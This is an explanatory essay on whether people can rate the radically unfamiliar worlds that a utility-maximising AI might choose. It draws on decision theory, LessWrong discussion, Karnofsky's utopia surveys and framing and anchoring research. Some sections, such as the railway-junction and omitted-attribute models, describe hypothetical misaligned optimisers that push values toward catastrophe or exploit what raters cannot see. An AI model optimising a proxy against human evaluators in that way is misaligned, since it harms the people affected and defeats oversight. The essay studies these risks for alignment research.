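# How People Can Rate Radically Unfamiliar Worlds That an Optimiser Might Produce

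## Why a maximiser's chosen world is hard to rate

A utility function gives every possible outcome a number, higher for outcomes that an agent prefers. An outcome can be as small as a cup of tea or as large as a whole world. An agent that maximises a utility function over worlds picks the world with the highest number from those it could bring about. Researchers on AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to act as people intend, study such agents because a powerful AI system might behave roughly like one. A natural test of the agent's choice is whether most people would rate it highly. This test requires people to be able to rate the chosen world, which may resemble nothing that anyone has lived in or read about.

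A "world" here means a complete way things could be, including everything that no report of it mentions. Technical writers often call this a "world-state". A rating is the score or rank a person gives a world based on the evidence they are shown. A world's true value is how good it is by the standard the rating should track, such as the same person's fully informed judgement. The optimiser is any agent or procedure that searches through worlds and picks the one that scores highest.

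### Utility functions and what it means to maximise one

In the standard construction, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) presents step by step, a person first compares options in pairs, judging which of each pair is at least as good as the other. Suppose the person can compare every pair (completeness) and, whenever they judge B at least as good as A and C at least as good as B, they also judge C at least as good as A (transitivity). They can then rank any finite set of options and assign numbers that reflect the ranking. Only the order matters at this stage, so 1, 2, 3 and 1, 50, 51 carry the same information.

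John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern used lotteries to measure how much better one option is than another. For example, someone might like Cardiff best of three holiday destinations, then Bangkok, then Amsterdam. A researcher could offer them either a certain trip to Bangkok or a lottery between Cardiff and Amsterdam, and raise the chance of Cardiff until they are indifferent. If that happens at a chance of three in four, Bangkok gets 0.75 on a scale where Amsterdam is 0 and Cardiff is 1. These two endpoints are arbitrary, so two people can have the same three numbers even if one would love to visit Cardiff and the other considers it the least bad option. Any test that involves many people therefore needs further assumptions to add or compare their utilities.

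Utility theory does not determine what anyone should want. As Arbital's *Utility function* points out, it does not require chocolate ice cream to have more utility than vanilla, and it is distinct from utilitarianism, the moral philosophy with a similar name.

Maximisation can come in degrees. Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026), in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, define an optimiser as a procedure that takes a value function g, a starting probability p(x) for each world-state x, and a number k for optimising power. At k = 0 the probabilities stay as they were. As k grows, they pile up on the states with the highest values. One example, the Boltzmann optimiser, assigns each state the probability

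p(x) · e^(k·g(x)) ÷ Σ p(y) · e^(k·g(y)),

where the sum runs over all states y.

Cross and colleagues illustrate the danger with a railway junction. An agent controls two switches, which gives four possible states. People value the state in which both trains go straight at 0.9, the two states in which one train turns at 0.7 and 0.4, and the crash that follows if both turn at 0. The agent's function assigns the same values to the first three states but gives the crash 1.0. If all four states are equally likely at the start, the expected value to people is 0.5. With k = 10 in the formula, the chance of a crash rises to about 70 per cent and the expected value falls to about 0.26. With k = 100, a crash is almost certain. Cross and colleagues prove that, in any finite world where people regard no state as perfect, there is a catastrophic function like this one that is wrong about only one state.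 Their theorem does not estimate how often real errors would be this damaging.

### Why the maximum tends to lie far from familiar worlds

Nobody can picture all the worlds a powerful optimiser could produce, as a railway engineer can picture every state of a junction that has only four. Only a small fraction of those worlds resemble human history, and nothing keeps the search near them unless the utility function rewards resemblance to the past.

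The chosen world is likely to be even less familiar if the maximiser's function omits things people care about. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models a function that covers only some of the attributes people value. If the function always rises with the attributes it covers, and the optimisation converges, every omitted attribute ends at its minimum. This happens because the agent can raise the score by moving resources from an omitted attribute to a covered one, as long as any remain. On this model, a function that covered health and wealth but omitted privacy would produce a healthy, wealthy world with as little privacy as possible. Few people have ever had to judge a world with one good at its maximum and another at its minimum.

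Maximising a faithful function might produce a world just as strange. Forethought's *No Easy Eutopia* (2025) argues that, on moral views that add up value across space and time, the best use of resources probably achieves far more per unit than almost any other use. The best future would then repeat one very efficient arrangement as often as possible, and that arrangement might be a planet with a long history or a brief experience of bliss on a computer the size of a sugar cube. The paper also offers a toy model in which the value of the future is the product of five independent factors, each equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. Each factor averages 0.5, but the average future is worth only about 0.03, and even a future at the 99.9th percentile is worth about 0.48. To reach that level, the five factors must have a geometric mean of about 0.86, so the best worlds are the rare ones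 in which all five factors are high, and today's world is far from that.

These arguments describe only what tends to happen. A function could give its top score to a wide range of quite ordinary worlds, and Forethought concedes that a narrow class of moral views would do so, though it finds those views implausible. Still, the arguments suggest that anyone who proposes to check an optimiser's choice by asking people should expect to ask them about an unfamiliar world.

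### Ruthenis's criterion

Thane Ruthenis proposed such a check in the LessWrong post *How Would an Utopia-Maximizer Look Like?*. Ruthenis looks for a utility function whose maximising world is "ranked as very high by the standards of most humans' preferences", and deliberately chooses "very high" over "best". In the post's example, one person loves pizza and is offended that seafood exists, while another has the opposite tastes. No world is perfect for both, but both could be happy enough in a world where people eat what they like and never encounter the food they hate. Ruthenis hopes that one function could satisfy most people because he thinks their preferences converge when described more abstractly, as "tasty food" rather than "pizza" or "seafood".

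Ruthenis also rejects the assumption that a maximising world must be frozen or uniform. The maximum would cover an enormous class of world-states, and people could change, make friends and reform their societies without taking the world out of that class. This answers the fear of a static utopia, but the worlds in the class would be no more like the present, so they would still be hard to rate.

The post states the criterion only in words. The formula that follows is an addition made here, not something Ruthenis wrote. Let w* be the world that the optimiser picks from the feasible worlds, and let N be the number of people. For each person i, let r_i(w) be the share of feasible worlds that i ranks strictly above w. Then

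S_p(w) = (number of people with r_i(w) < p/100) ÷ N

is the share of people for whom w falls in the top p per cent of their own ranking. The criterion holds if S_p(w*) is more than one half for some small p, such as 1.

The formula uses ranks because each person's rank order is meaningful without comparing utilities between people. However, ranks don't show how strongly people prefer one world to another. If 60 people in 100 put w* in their top 1 per cent and the other 40 regard it as a horror, S_1(w*) is 0.6 and the world passes. A stricter version could require a larger majority, or add a condition that almost nobody ranks the world near the bottom.

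"The top 1 per cent of feasible worlds" also means little without a rule for counting worlds. If every physically possible arrangement of matter counts equally, nearly all worlds contain no life, and a miserable world might reach the top 1 per cent just because it contains people. Forethought avoids this by weighting futures by how likely they are, and defines a best feasible future as one at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go. The same weighting suits the formula here, and p = 0.01 then matches Forethought's threshold.

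A more basic worry is that people may not have rankings of this kind at all. Many philosophers deny that rationality requires complete preferences. Someone may have no settled view on whether it is better for two more people to learn to read or for two more to reach the age of sixty. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, go further and argue that people construct preferences from their reasons and values rather than having them ready-made. The formula can still handle incomplete preferences if r_i(w) becomes a range that covers every consistent way of filling in the missing comparisons. But if asking people creates their preferences, their ratings will depend partly on how they are asked.

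It therefore matters which preferences go into the formula. Present preferences are the ranking a person would give now, with their current knowledge and concepts. Informed preferences are the ranking they would give if they knew the relevant facts, understood what life in each world was like and had time to reflect. A commenter on Ruthenis's post gives the example of an angry teenager who, after a break-up, firmly says they want to die; the reply is that the teenager wants this in the moment but probably wouldn't on reflection. Surveys and votes collect present preferences, whereas most people who propose the criterion presumably care about informed ones. Ruthenis worries that the only way to work out someone's informed preferences may be to simulate their mind, and that the result might depend on the order in which the simulated person meets new ideas. If so, a person has several equally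 legitimate informed rankings, and whether a world passes could depend on which one is used.

### The stages of a rating

Between a world and its selection lie several steps, and an error can enter at each:

1. The world itself, complete in every detail.
2. The evidence shown to the rater: a description, a simulated visit, or the verdict of someone the rater trusts.
3. The judgement, in which the rater works out what the evidence implies and how much it matters.
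4. The score, in which the rater turns that judgement into a number or a rank.
5. The selection, in which the optimiser compares scores and picks the highest.

A rater sees only evidence about a world, so any consistent rater will give the same score to two worlds that produce identical evidence, however much their true values differ. A rater may also judge a world well but report the judgement badly, for example because they have already given ten out of ten to a worse world. A maximiser also searches for the highest score, which favours worlds whose scores are too high.

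### Missing facts and missing concepts

A rater may misjudge an unfamiliar world because they lack facts about it or because they lack the concepts to value those facts. For example, a rater might not know that a peaceful society keeps the peace by drugging its water. Once they are told, they know how to judge it. But if a rater lacks the concepts, a longer briefing may not help.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience* introduces its subject with Frank Jackson's story of Mary, which illustrates the second gap. Mary has lived all her life in a black and white room. She has studied the physics of colour and read extensive testimony about red, but Jackson argues that she still does not know what seeing red is like. The philosopher L. A. Paul applies this idea to major choices such as becoming a parent. She argues that nobody can know beforehand what such an experience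 will be like, and that it may also change the person's core preferences. This change complicates the idea of informed preferences, because someone who comes to understand a world may no longer want what they wanted when they first rated it.

Several philosophers think Paul overstates how hard it is to judge an experience before having it. Elizabeth Harman and Meena Krishnamurthy argue that related experiences, such as helping to raise a much younger sibling, give real evidence about parenthood. Amy Kind holds that unfamiliar experiences are harder to imagine only in degree. Zimmerman and Ullman provide some empirical support. They model how people reason about novelty, and find that people can make informed choices about an unfamiliar yellow grape from what they know of green and red ones. These replies work best when people already know something similar. According to the encyclopedia entry,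 they are weakest for extreme changes such as gaining or losing a sense. A world of minds unlike ours seems closer to that kind of change than to an unfamiliar grape.

Testimony is also of limited help. Sarah Moss points out that if half of all parents call childbirth miraculous, a prospective parent can conclude that they have a 50% chance of finding it miraculous only if they know they do not belong to some exceptional group. People rating a world that nobody has yet lived in have no such reports to start from.

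A rater may also fail to notice that they lack a concept. Decision theorists distinguish people who suspect they have overlooked some possibility from people who don't. Raters without that suspicion will give a confident score, while those who have it can allow for what they may have missed, perhaps by recalling how often new discoveries have changed their minds, as Grant and Quiggin suggest.

### Three invented worlds

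Three examples make the difference between these gaps concrete.

World A is today's world without cancer, hunger or violence. Almost everyone has the concepts to value it, because they know what illness, hunger and fear are like. A rater might still lack facts, such as what ended the violence. World A is a more modest version of what Forethought calls common-sense utopia, a future of a hundred billion happy and free people with very little suffering among animals or "non-biological beings". Forethought argues that even that future could miss most of the achievable value, for instance by staying small, so a familiar world could be rated highly and still be far from the best.

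World B holds 10¹⁵ digital people, more than a hundred thousand times the number of humans now alive, and their emotions differ from ours. The term "digital people" comes from Holden Karnofsky's *Digital People Would Be An Even Bigger Deal* (2021) and here means people who exist as computer systems and have experiences. They say that they are content, and in World B this is true, but no human has had the feeling they describe. A rater could read a full account of their institutions, their daily lives and even the workings of their minds and still, like Mary, not know what that feeling is like.

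Such a world is far off but plausible. *Futures with Digital Minds* (Caviola and Saad, 2025) surveyed 67 specialists in early 2025 about computer systems capable of subjective experience. The median estimates were a 90 per cent chance that such minds are possible in principle and a 65 per cent chance that someone will create them by 2100. Respondents were also asked to assume that the first one arrives by 2040. Their median estimates implied that, within five years of its arrival, the minds' collective capacity for welfare could match that of a billion humans. They disagreed on whether that welfare would be good or bad on balance. Caviola and Saad warn that their sample probably over-represents people who take the subject seriously, so the figures are better evidence that World B deserves thought than that it will come about.

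World C fits every description of World B, but its people report contentment whatever they feel, even if they are numb or in agony. A rater who relies on those descriptions must give B and C the same score. Adding more raters, changing p in the formula or providing more descriptions of this kind will not distinguish the two worlds, because none of these shows what the people in C feel.

A difference between worlds may matter even if no rater can detect it. Commenters on Ruthenis's post debated a similar question about people placed in a perfect fake reality without their knowledge. One held that the deception matters only to those who see through it. The reply was that many people have preferences about what is actually true, and that humanity does not want to be deceived in this way. World C makes this reply easier to accept, because any suffering there is felt by the inhabitants even though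 no rater can see it.

Respondents to Caviola and Saad's survey expected only a minority of digital minds to systematically and falsely deny having experiences. But Caviola and Saad noted that a small percentage of a large population is still a large number, and one per cent of World B's population, for example, is ten trillion people.

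## Rating a world from a description

The simplest way to ask people about a possible world is to describe it. A description is any finite account of a world, so it always leaves something out. If a world had only 1,000 independent yes-or-no features, a description that settled 100 of them would still fit 2⁹⁰⁰ worlds, a number with 271 digits. *How Would an Utopia-Maximizer Look Like?* gives the example of the sentence "I'm happy", which fits an enormous number of arrangements of the speaker's atoms.

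### How readers fill the gaps

A rater has to give one score to this whole class of worlds. As a simplified model, let v(w) be the value the rater would put on world w if they understood it fully, and let q(w) be the weight their imagination gives to w after they read the description. Their rating is

R = Σ q(w) · v(w),

where the sum runs over every world that fits the description. An accurate rating would replace q(w) with p(w), the real chance that the described world is w. Nothing guarantees that the two are close, because q comes from the reader's head and p depends on how someone, or some optimiser, picked the world. Real readers probably picture a scene or two and don't average anything, which could make the error larger.

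Rating a world from its description can produce a large error. The inhabitants of worlds B and C report the same contentment, but only B's feel it. If B's true value is 90 and C's is 10, on a scale of 0 to 100, a reader who gives C a weight of 5 per cent will rate both at 86, because the two worlds share a description. That rating is 4 points too low for B and 76 points too high for C. A score of 50 would be 40 points out for each, and any other score would be further out for one of them.

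Adding "and their contentment is real" would help only if the author had some way to check beyond asking the inhabitants.

Readers fill in what a description leaves out from memory, fiction and stereotype. In *Why Describing Utopia Goes Badly*, Karnofsky describes doing this when he read Wikipedia's summary of *Walden Two*, B. F. Skinner's novel about a planned community. Members work about four hours a day, choose their own leisure and have ample food and sleep. Each sentence sounded to him like an improvement on life today for most people. Yet he pictured fake smiles, half-hearted games of tennis and a vague pressure not to complain, none of which was in the summary. When he reached the communal child-rearing and the taboo on thanking people, he was picturing Aldous Huxley's dystopia *Brave New World*.

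Karnofsky mostly supplied a guess about the inhabitants, in particular whether their friendliness was sincere. Such guesses seem to matter a good deal. In eight studies reported in *Collective futures* (Bain, Hornsey and colleagues, 2013), 595 people in total imagined society in 2050 after a single change. The change varied by study and included climate change being mitigated, abortion laws being relaxed, marijuana being legalised and a religious group gaining power. Participants rated how this society would differ from today's in its problems (such as crime and inequality), its development (such as education and technology), and the character and values of its people. They also reported present attitudes and intentions that would help or hinder the change, such as willingness to vote for a Muslim politician. Only expected benevolence, meaning how warm and moral people would be, was consistently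 and uniquely associated with those attitudes.

The causation could run the other way, since people who already favour legal marijuana may imagine a kinder society because they favour it. The imagined societies were also human and only a few decades off. But if the pattern extends to stranger worlds, a rating of World B will depend heavily on whether the reader, who has never met a digital person, imagines digital people as warm.

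### Karnofsky's survey of utopias

Karnofsky also collected descriptions of utopias from existing writing, mostly fiction, and wrote some of his own. He then asked several hundred people to rate the most appealing ones through Positly, an online survey platform. No complete utopia averaged as high as 4 on a 5-point scale.

A description centred on freedom did best. In that world, people could do anything that didn't interfere with someone else's life, buy and sell whatever they liked, and choose how to educate their children. Technology and wealth let everyone afford what they wanted. It still scored below 4, even though the description stipulated that everyone felt happy and fulfilled and had strong friendships. Karnofsky had not expected it to do best, because his respondents overwhelmingly identified with the political left. A utopia he had written around government did very badly.

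That political slant is one reason not to generalise from the survey to most people. Another is that each score is for a particular description of a world, and a better writer might have earned the same world a higher score. The scores also can't be converted into the ranks that Ruthenis's criterion requires. Someone could give a world 3 out of 5 because it disappoints them and still prefer it to 99 per cent of the worlds that could come about.

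People rated single properties much higher than whole worlds. In *Visualizing Utopia*, Karnofsky reports that "no one goes hungry", "there is no violent conflict" and "there is no discrimination by race or gender" each scored 4.5 or higher. Arithmetic may explain part of the difference. If a utopia has ten features, and each independently puts off 5 per cent of readers, only about 60 per cent will find nothing to dislike.

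How people fill in the gaps probably matters more. Someone who reads "no one goes hungry" most likely imagines the present world with hunger removed, which is close to World A, and rates that. An optimiser need not produce that world. A planet with nobody on it has no hunger, violent conflict or discrimination, so it satisfies all three of these popular properties. World C could satisfy them too.

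### Dull, homogeneous and alien

Karnofsky thinks the scores are low because descriptions of utopia tend to sound dull, homogeneous and alien. They sound dull because they leave out conflict, and people get much of their satisfaction, humour and friendship from dealing with difficulty. They sound homogeneous because an author who wants to be specific has to pick particular ways of living, each of which appeals to a small part of the population, and readers then imagine everybody living like that. They sound alien because people value many things about their present lives that they can't easily name, so an imagined world will feel as if something is missing.

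On this account, the descriptions are largely at fault, and the worlds themselves might be fine. Karnofsky suggests that an accurate description of today's world could have sounded like a horrible dystopia to most people a thousand years ago, though he thinks today's world is probably much better on the whole. His survey can't confirm that the descriptions are at fault, because it has no independent measure of how good the described worlds would be, and some of them may really be dull.

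An author can keep a utopia from sounding homogeneous or alien by describing it vaguely. The freedom utopia resembles the framework in Robert Nozick's *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, in which people move voluntarily between communities and can start their own if they dislike what they find. Readers can imagine keeping whatever they like about their present lives. Karnofsky concedes that such a world is hard to picture and therefore not very compelling. Adding concrete detail makes it easier to picture but brings back the three complaints.

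Karnofsky later tried to illustrate this trade-off with a range of worlds. The most conservative is today's world without cancer, which almost anyone would accept but few would find inspiring. In the most radical, everyone is in a state of maximum pleasure at all times, which many people regard as a dystopia. A world in between has far more ambitious art. A "song" there might consist of living through fifty years of a fictional person's life, including marriage and divorce, and then hearing the right music in a bar. People in this world still compete, get jealous and fail. When Karnofsky adds a version in which nearly everyone has become much calmer about failure, he finds it already feels a little duller and more alien.

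He finds none of these four worlds satisfying, but he finds a fifth fairly satisfying. In it, each person starts in a waiting room with a door to each of the four worlds, picks one, and decides in advance how they will later reconsider. Anyone can also design a new world and add a door to it. One reader's reaction is weak evidence, but it fits his survey, where a description built around choice also came first.

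Choice-based descriptions leave raters even more to imagine than other kinds do. *Mapping Positive Visions of Post-AGI Futures*, a review of proposals for the period after artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that matches people across most tasks), separates visions that specify a destination from those that specify a "generator", a set of conditions or processes meant to lead to good outcomes. The advantage of a generator is that nobody needs to know yet what the best outcome is, but a person rating one has to predict where it leads. In the review's example, a society that guarantees everyone the right to leave any community might stay diverse, or a few ways of life might outcompete the rest, leaving little variety. Readers who like the rule are probably picturing the diverse version.

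### How much of a good thing people want

People also show a distaste for unbroken pleasure when they design a life for themselves. In *How much is enough in a perfect world?* (2018), Hornsey, Bain and colleagues asked people to choose their ideal levels of happiness, pleasure, freedom, health and self-esteem on scales from 0 to 100. The first study had 2,392 participants in nine countries and regions. The second had 5,650 participants in 27 countries and regions, after the researchers removed people who failed an attention check.

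In both studies the average ideals mostly fell between 70 and 80. In the first, more than a third of participants wanted perfect health, but fewer than one in ten wanted maximum happiness, defined on the scale as "only happiness, no sadness ever". Participants could choose any IQ, and they chose about 123 on average, well below the 160 labelled "exceptionally gifted" on the questionnaire. When asked how long they would live if a pill kept them young forever, they gave a median answer of 120 years, and 29 per cent wrote "forever".

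People in countries shaped by traditions such as Buddhism, Confucianism and Hinduism set lower ideals for themselves than people in other countries, by about six points in each study. Reluctance to tick the ends of a scale might explain part of this, but they also chose shorter lives on a question that had no scale. Ideals for society did not differ reliably between the two groups. Hornsey and colleagues suggest this may be partly because participants found a perfect society harder to imagine than a perfect life.

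These answers count against any optimiser that treats more of a good thing as always better. A world that pushed happiness to 100 would exceed the level that more than nine in ten participants in the first study said they wanted. But the answers reflect what people want now. Someone who chooses 80 may be thinking of sadness as they know it, connected to love and to learning from mistakes, and may not have considered a life that keeps both without sadness. The studies don't show whether people would choose a higher number if they knew more.

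### Polls about futures with advanced AI

Several recent polls have asked Americans about futures that AI might bring, and most of them are about a world where people no longer need to work. *my hobby running deranged surveys*, a LessWrong post, has the widest range of questions. Starting in early 2025, its author paid an online polling service to survey samples of 200 to 500 people. One question described a world in which everyone works on whatever they want, for as long as they want, with a high quality of life, while robots do the rest. The author expected at least 80 per cent to think this would be better, but only 51 per cent did, and 25 per cent thought it would be worse.

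The author suspected that the robots had reminded people of AI taking jobs, so in a second version magic produced the goods at nobody's expense. Support fell to 38 per cent, with 34 per cent opposed. A third version multiplied everyone's income by ten after inflation, and 39 per cent were in favour and 19 per cent against. So dislike of AI can't be the whole explanation, although the wording clearly matters.

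Readers of the post proposed several others. Many people get a sense of meaning from being needed at work. Some distrust any offer that sounds too good to be true, and some answer "no" to any scenario they consider impossible. One reader thought such a world would be hell within two years, citing what happens to lottery winners and men who retire. In each case, people add consequences, motives or odds that the question left out.

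Other surveys have found similar unease about work and purpose. In *Human Purpose in Peril*, Rainie and Anderson (2026) report a May 2026 survey of US adults in which 64 per cent agreed that AI will undermine people's sense of purpose by replacing them in most tasks. The other 36 per cent chose the statement that AI will help people find greater purpose by freeing them from most routine tasks. Losing "most tasks" is a bigger change than losing most "routine tasks", so the split partly reflects which future each respondent thought more likely. *How Americans Feel About a World Without Paid Work* draws on a separate survey and concludes that Americans would not welcome a world in which AI handles most work and people do what interests them. In November 2026, Teslo's *Building an unpopular world* (2026) described a poll of slightly more than 2,000 Americans by the firm Blue Rose Research and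 reported that they do not regard Silicon Valley's visions of an AI utopia as positive.

This shows that worlds their advocates consider obviously good can fail to win a clear majority when described in a sentence or two, but not that people would dislike living in them.

Adding sentences that rule out a bad feature of a world may not change how people rate it. The LessWrong author also asked whether people would choose to live forever in perfect health and youth, with the freedom to change their minds, and 66 per cent said yes. This is more than twice the share who wrote "forever" in Hornsey and colleagues' study, though the samples differed and the earlier question didn't mention changing one's mind. Those with doubts worried mainly about overpopulation and inequality. When the author ran the question again and stipulated that both problems were solved, the answers barely changed. The author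 guesses that the stated worries weren't the real ones, but respondents may instead have been thinking only of their own lives.

### Whether preferences converge in the abstract

People agree about hunger and violence but disagree about whole worlds. Ruthenis draws a similar contrast in hoping that preferences converge when the world is described more abstractly. A more abstract description has fewer objects (there are fewer countries than people), and each object has fewer possible states (there are fewer moods than arrangements of a brain's atoms). Many concrete states therefore map to one abstract state, and some preferences that conflict at the concrete level become the same preference at a more abstract one. He suggests that at the most abstract level, most people might share a preference for something like "human flourishing", though he thinks this counting argument only slightly supports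 his hope.

A toy model in the comments on the post makes the idea precise. A system has six concrete states, a to f. States a, b and c count as the abstract state x, and d, e and f count as y. One person prefers a to b and b to c, the other has the reverse order of preference, and both consider d, e and f far worse than the first three. The numbers below are illustrative.

| Concrete state | Abstract state | Value to person 1 | Value to person 2 |
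|---|---|---|---|
| a | x | 10 | 8 |
| b | x | 9 | 9 |
| c | x | 8 | 10 |
| d, e or f | y | 0 | 0 |

No state is best for both people, but both prefer x to y. They could let someone pick a state from x at random without having to discuss a, b and c. That would be worth 9 to each of them on average.

The model also shows how Ruthenis's criterion could hold. Suppose the worlds in x make up less than 1 per cent of all feasible worlds, and everyone ranks each of them above every world in y. Then every world in x is in everyone's top 1 per cent.

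The value of that result depends on the differences within x. One commenter replaced the second person with a flatworm, so that a is the ideal world for the human, b is the status quo and c is the ideal world for the flatworm. The human still prefers x to y but would not be "happy enough" with c. If c is worth 1 to the human and a is worth 10, an optimiser that treats x as a single target may lose most of what the human cares about. The reply was that the human would still be glad to avoid y, and that a richer model would allow better bargains, such as leaving the flatworm its own cubic mile of ground. But such a bargain has to refer to concrete states, which the abstraction was supposed to avoid.

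A deeper objection is that two people may sort concrete worlds differently. Almost everyone would agree to make the world "good" instead of "bad", but this agreement doesn't help in choosing a world if they disagree about which worlds are good. In the toy model, suppose one person counts a, b and c as flourishing while the other counts c, d and e. Both will tell a pollster that they want flourishing. If an optimiser adopts the first person's sorting and picks a, the second person gets a world that they don't count as flourishing.

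The defence in the comments relies on the natural abstraction hypothesis, the idea that the world itself determines which high-level summaries are accurate. People with different values who look for a simpler description of a vast number of moving particles may all find that the particles form two bodies orbiting each other. If "flourishing" were like "two bodies in orbit", everyone would sort worlds in the same way. The critic replied that people can share an accurate concept, such as "food that each person finds tasty", that doesn't capture what any of them values, and that they then can't use it to decide what to do. The hypothesis seems much more plausible for orbits than for "flourishing" or "fairness". As Karnofsky notes, some people think a good world must eliminate economic inequality and others think it important to preserve it, and both groups could call their world fair.

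Polling on AI policy gives some support to each side. Fathom's *AI Governance* asked Americans about principles for a good future with AI and then added trade-offs. When the question mentioned no trade-off, 83 per cent supported slowing the development of AGI until people understand the risks better. Asked to choose between international coordination on AGI and full American control of the country's own course, respondents split 49 to 41. But 87 per cent still considered accountability for harms important when the question mentioned liability risks for companies, so some agreement on abstract principles persists when people are told about the trade-offs.

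Two people who both say they want flourishing can find out whether they mean the same thing by rating specific worlds and comparing their ratings. This requires concrete descriptions, which Karnofsky expects to sound dull, homogeneous and alien.

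## How wording, order and comparison change a rating

People often rate the same facts differently when the wording, order or comparison changes. This is called a framing effect. Comparing two people's ratings of a world is useful only if each person would have given much the same rating had the facts been presented differently.

### Gains and losses

The best-known framing effect comes from a problem that the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman published in 1981 and that *The Reversal Test* (Bostrom and Ord, 2006) sets out in full. People imagined a disease that would otherwise kill 600 Americans and chose between two programmes. One group could save 200 people for certain, or take a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody, and 72 per cent chose the certain option. A second group had the same options, described as deaths: 400 people would die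 for certain, or there was a one-third chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that all 600 would. Only 22 per cent of this group chose the certain option.

Readers tend to compare "200 people will be saved" with everyone dying, so the 200 survivors look like a gain worth securing, but they tend to compare "400 people will die" with everyone living, so only the gamble offers a chance of avoiding a loss. Expertise doesn't remove the effect. Bostrom and Ord cite a study in which doctors, like patients, changed their preferences between surgery and radiation for lung cancer when they were given death rates instead of survival rates.

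An unfamiliar world has no obvious reference point. A rater who compares World B with the present may first notice that its people have no human bodies, while one who compares it with an empty planet may first notice that they are content. Suppose an optimiser could either deliver World A for certain or take a gamble that could turn out much better or much worse. If the disease problem is a guide, raters will tend to choose World A when the outcomes are described as gains over the present, and the gamble when they are described as losses compared with the best outcome.

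Another of Tversky and Kahneman's problems shows that people can end up with an option that is worse by any standard. Wong and Feldman (2025), in *Choice Bracketing revisited*, repeated it as one of seven experiments with 896 Americans. Some participants chose between a sure gain of $240 and a 25 per cent chance of $1,000, and also between a sure loss of $750 and a 75 per cent chance of losing $1,000. Of these, 61 per cent took the sure gain and the risky loss, which together give a 25 per cent chance of winning $240 and a 75 per cent chance of losing $760. The opposite choices give a 25 per cent chance of winning $250 and a 75 per cent chance of losing $750, which is $10 better in either case.

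When Wong and Feldman showed people these totals, only 7 per cent picked the worse pair. When they presented each pair as a single option without adding up its parts, 63 per cent still did. Most people needed the sum done for them, even with all the facts in one place, and there is no agreed way to do that sum for a whole world.

### Anchoring on an arbitrary number

Anchoring occurs when a number people have seen earlier shifts their later judgement towards it. In *Coherent Arbitrariness*, Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec (2003) asked 55 business students whether they would buy each of six products at a price equal to the last two digits of their social security number, which is essentially random. The students then stated the most they would pay. Those with numbers in the top fifth would pay $56 on average for a cordless keyboard, compared with $16 for those in the bottom fifth. Yet more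 than 95 per cent of the students valued the keyboard more than a cordless trackball.

The students might have been unsure what keyboards cost. Ariely and colleagues therefore tested an unfamiliar experience with no market price, a high-pitched scream played through headphones. All 132 participants first heard 30 seconds of it, so they knew what they were valuing. The researchers asked some of them whether they would listen again for 10 cents, and others whether they would for 50 cents. Everyone then named the lowest payment they would accept for 10, 30 and 60 seconds of the sound. The average was about 40 cents in the 10-cent group and 60 cents in the 50-cent group. Both groups asked for more money for longer sounds, in nearly the same ratios, and the gap between the groups did not close over nine rounds.

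The order of the questions mattered too. In an experiment with longer sounds, one group first priced 100 seconds of listening and another first priced 600 seconds, and the two groups asked for fairly similar amounts. When they next priced 300 seconds, the first group raised its price to $5.56 and the second lowered its price to $3.65.

Ariely and colleagues call this pattern "coherent arbitrariness" because the first valuation is largely arbitrary and later ones are consistent with it. The first anchor can also influence people more than later anchors do. In one experiment, people heard three different unpleasant sounds, paired with anchors of 10, 50 and 90 cents in rising or falling order. For the third sound, those who had started at 90 cents asked for 63 cents and those who had started at 10 cents asked for 45, although the most recent anchor should have had the opposite effect.

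Seeing other people's answers didn't remove the anchor's effect either. When groups of six to eight people bid openly against each other, bids converged within each group but not between groups that started from different anchors. A panel of raters who have all answered the same opening question might therefore agree closely on an arbitrary score.

The first question people are asked can even affect whether they regard something as good or bad. *Tom Sawyer and the construction of value* (Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec, 2005) describes an experiment in which students heard that their professor would give a poetry reading. The researchers asked half of them whether they would pay $2 to attend, and the other half whether they would attend if paid $2. All the students then learned that the reading was free. In the first group, 35 per cent were willing to attend, against 8 per cent in the second.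 In a later version, students heard a one-minute sample and could see that a digit of their social security number decided which question they answered, so the question told them nothing about the quality of the reading. The figures were 49 and 9 per cent. Someone asked what they would pay to live in World B might similarly think better of it than someone asked how much compensation they would need.

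### How large the anchoring effect is

Later experiments have mostly found smaller effects. In *On the Robustness of Anchoring Effects in WTP and WTA Experiments*, Fudenberg, Levine and Maniadis (2012) found very weak anchoring for common goods and none for lotteries. In *One Swallow Doesn't Make a Summer*, Maniadis, Tufano and List (2014) repeated one of the original experiments and took the result as a reason to be cautious about initial findings. Uri, Joe and Leif (2013) replied in *Forthcoming in the American Economic Review*, a post on the blog Data Colada, that this result was entirely consistent with the original.

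*Anchoring in Economics* (Li, Maniadis and Sedikides, 2020) combined 53 studies and found a moderate anchoring effect overall, smaller than early experiments had suggested. Paying people according to their answers made no discernible difference. Anchoring is robust when people estimate facts, but results for preferences have been inconsistent (Yoon, Fong and Dimoka, 2019, *The robustness of anchoring effects on preferential judgments*).

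The keyboard prices are therefore a poor guide to how far an anchor would move the rating of a world. The effect could still be large for World B. Ariely and colleagues argue that ambiguity makes judgements more arbitrary, and that decisions about marriage or emigration are more prone to this than decisions about their poetry reading because they involve long streams of mixed experiences. A whole world involves far more of these, but it is also very different from a sound or a poem, so the findings may not apply.

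### Consistent ratings at an arbitrary level

Of all the framing effects, coherent arbitrariness probably matters most for unfamiliar worlds, because it leaves no contradictions for anyone to notice. As a simple model, let a rater's score for world w be

R(w) = m · v(w),

where v(w) is what the rater thinks of w relative to other worlds and m is a multiplier that depends on the first question they answered. Suppose two raters have the same v, but m is 1 for the first and 2/3 for the second. They rate three versions of World B. The first rater gives them 90, 60 and 30, and the second gives them 60, 40 and 20. Both put the versions in the same order, in the same ratios, and both would raise their scores if a version improved. An investigator who checked either set of answers for consistency would find nothing wrong. But if a world needs 50 points to pass, the first rater approves two versions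 and the second approves only one.

People can compare World A's life without cancer or hunger with lives they know, which limits how far m can drift. But they have little to compare World B with except their other ratings of strange worlds, which share the same m.

Arbitrary influences also affect a score out of 100 more easily than a price. Ariely and colleagues expected money to resist these influences, because people should know what a dollar is worth in small pleasures. They remarked that an arbitrary level would have been predictable and uninteresting if they had asked for scores in "points", which is the usual form for ratings of worlds.

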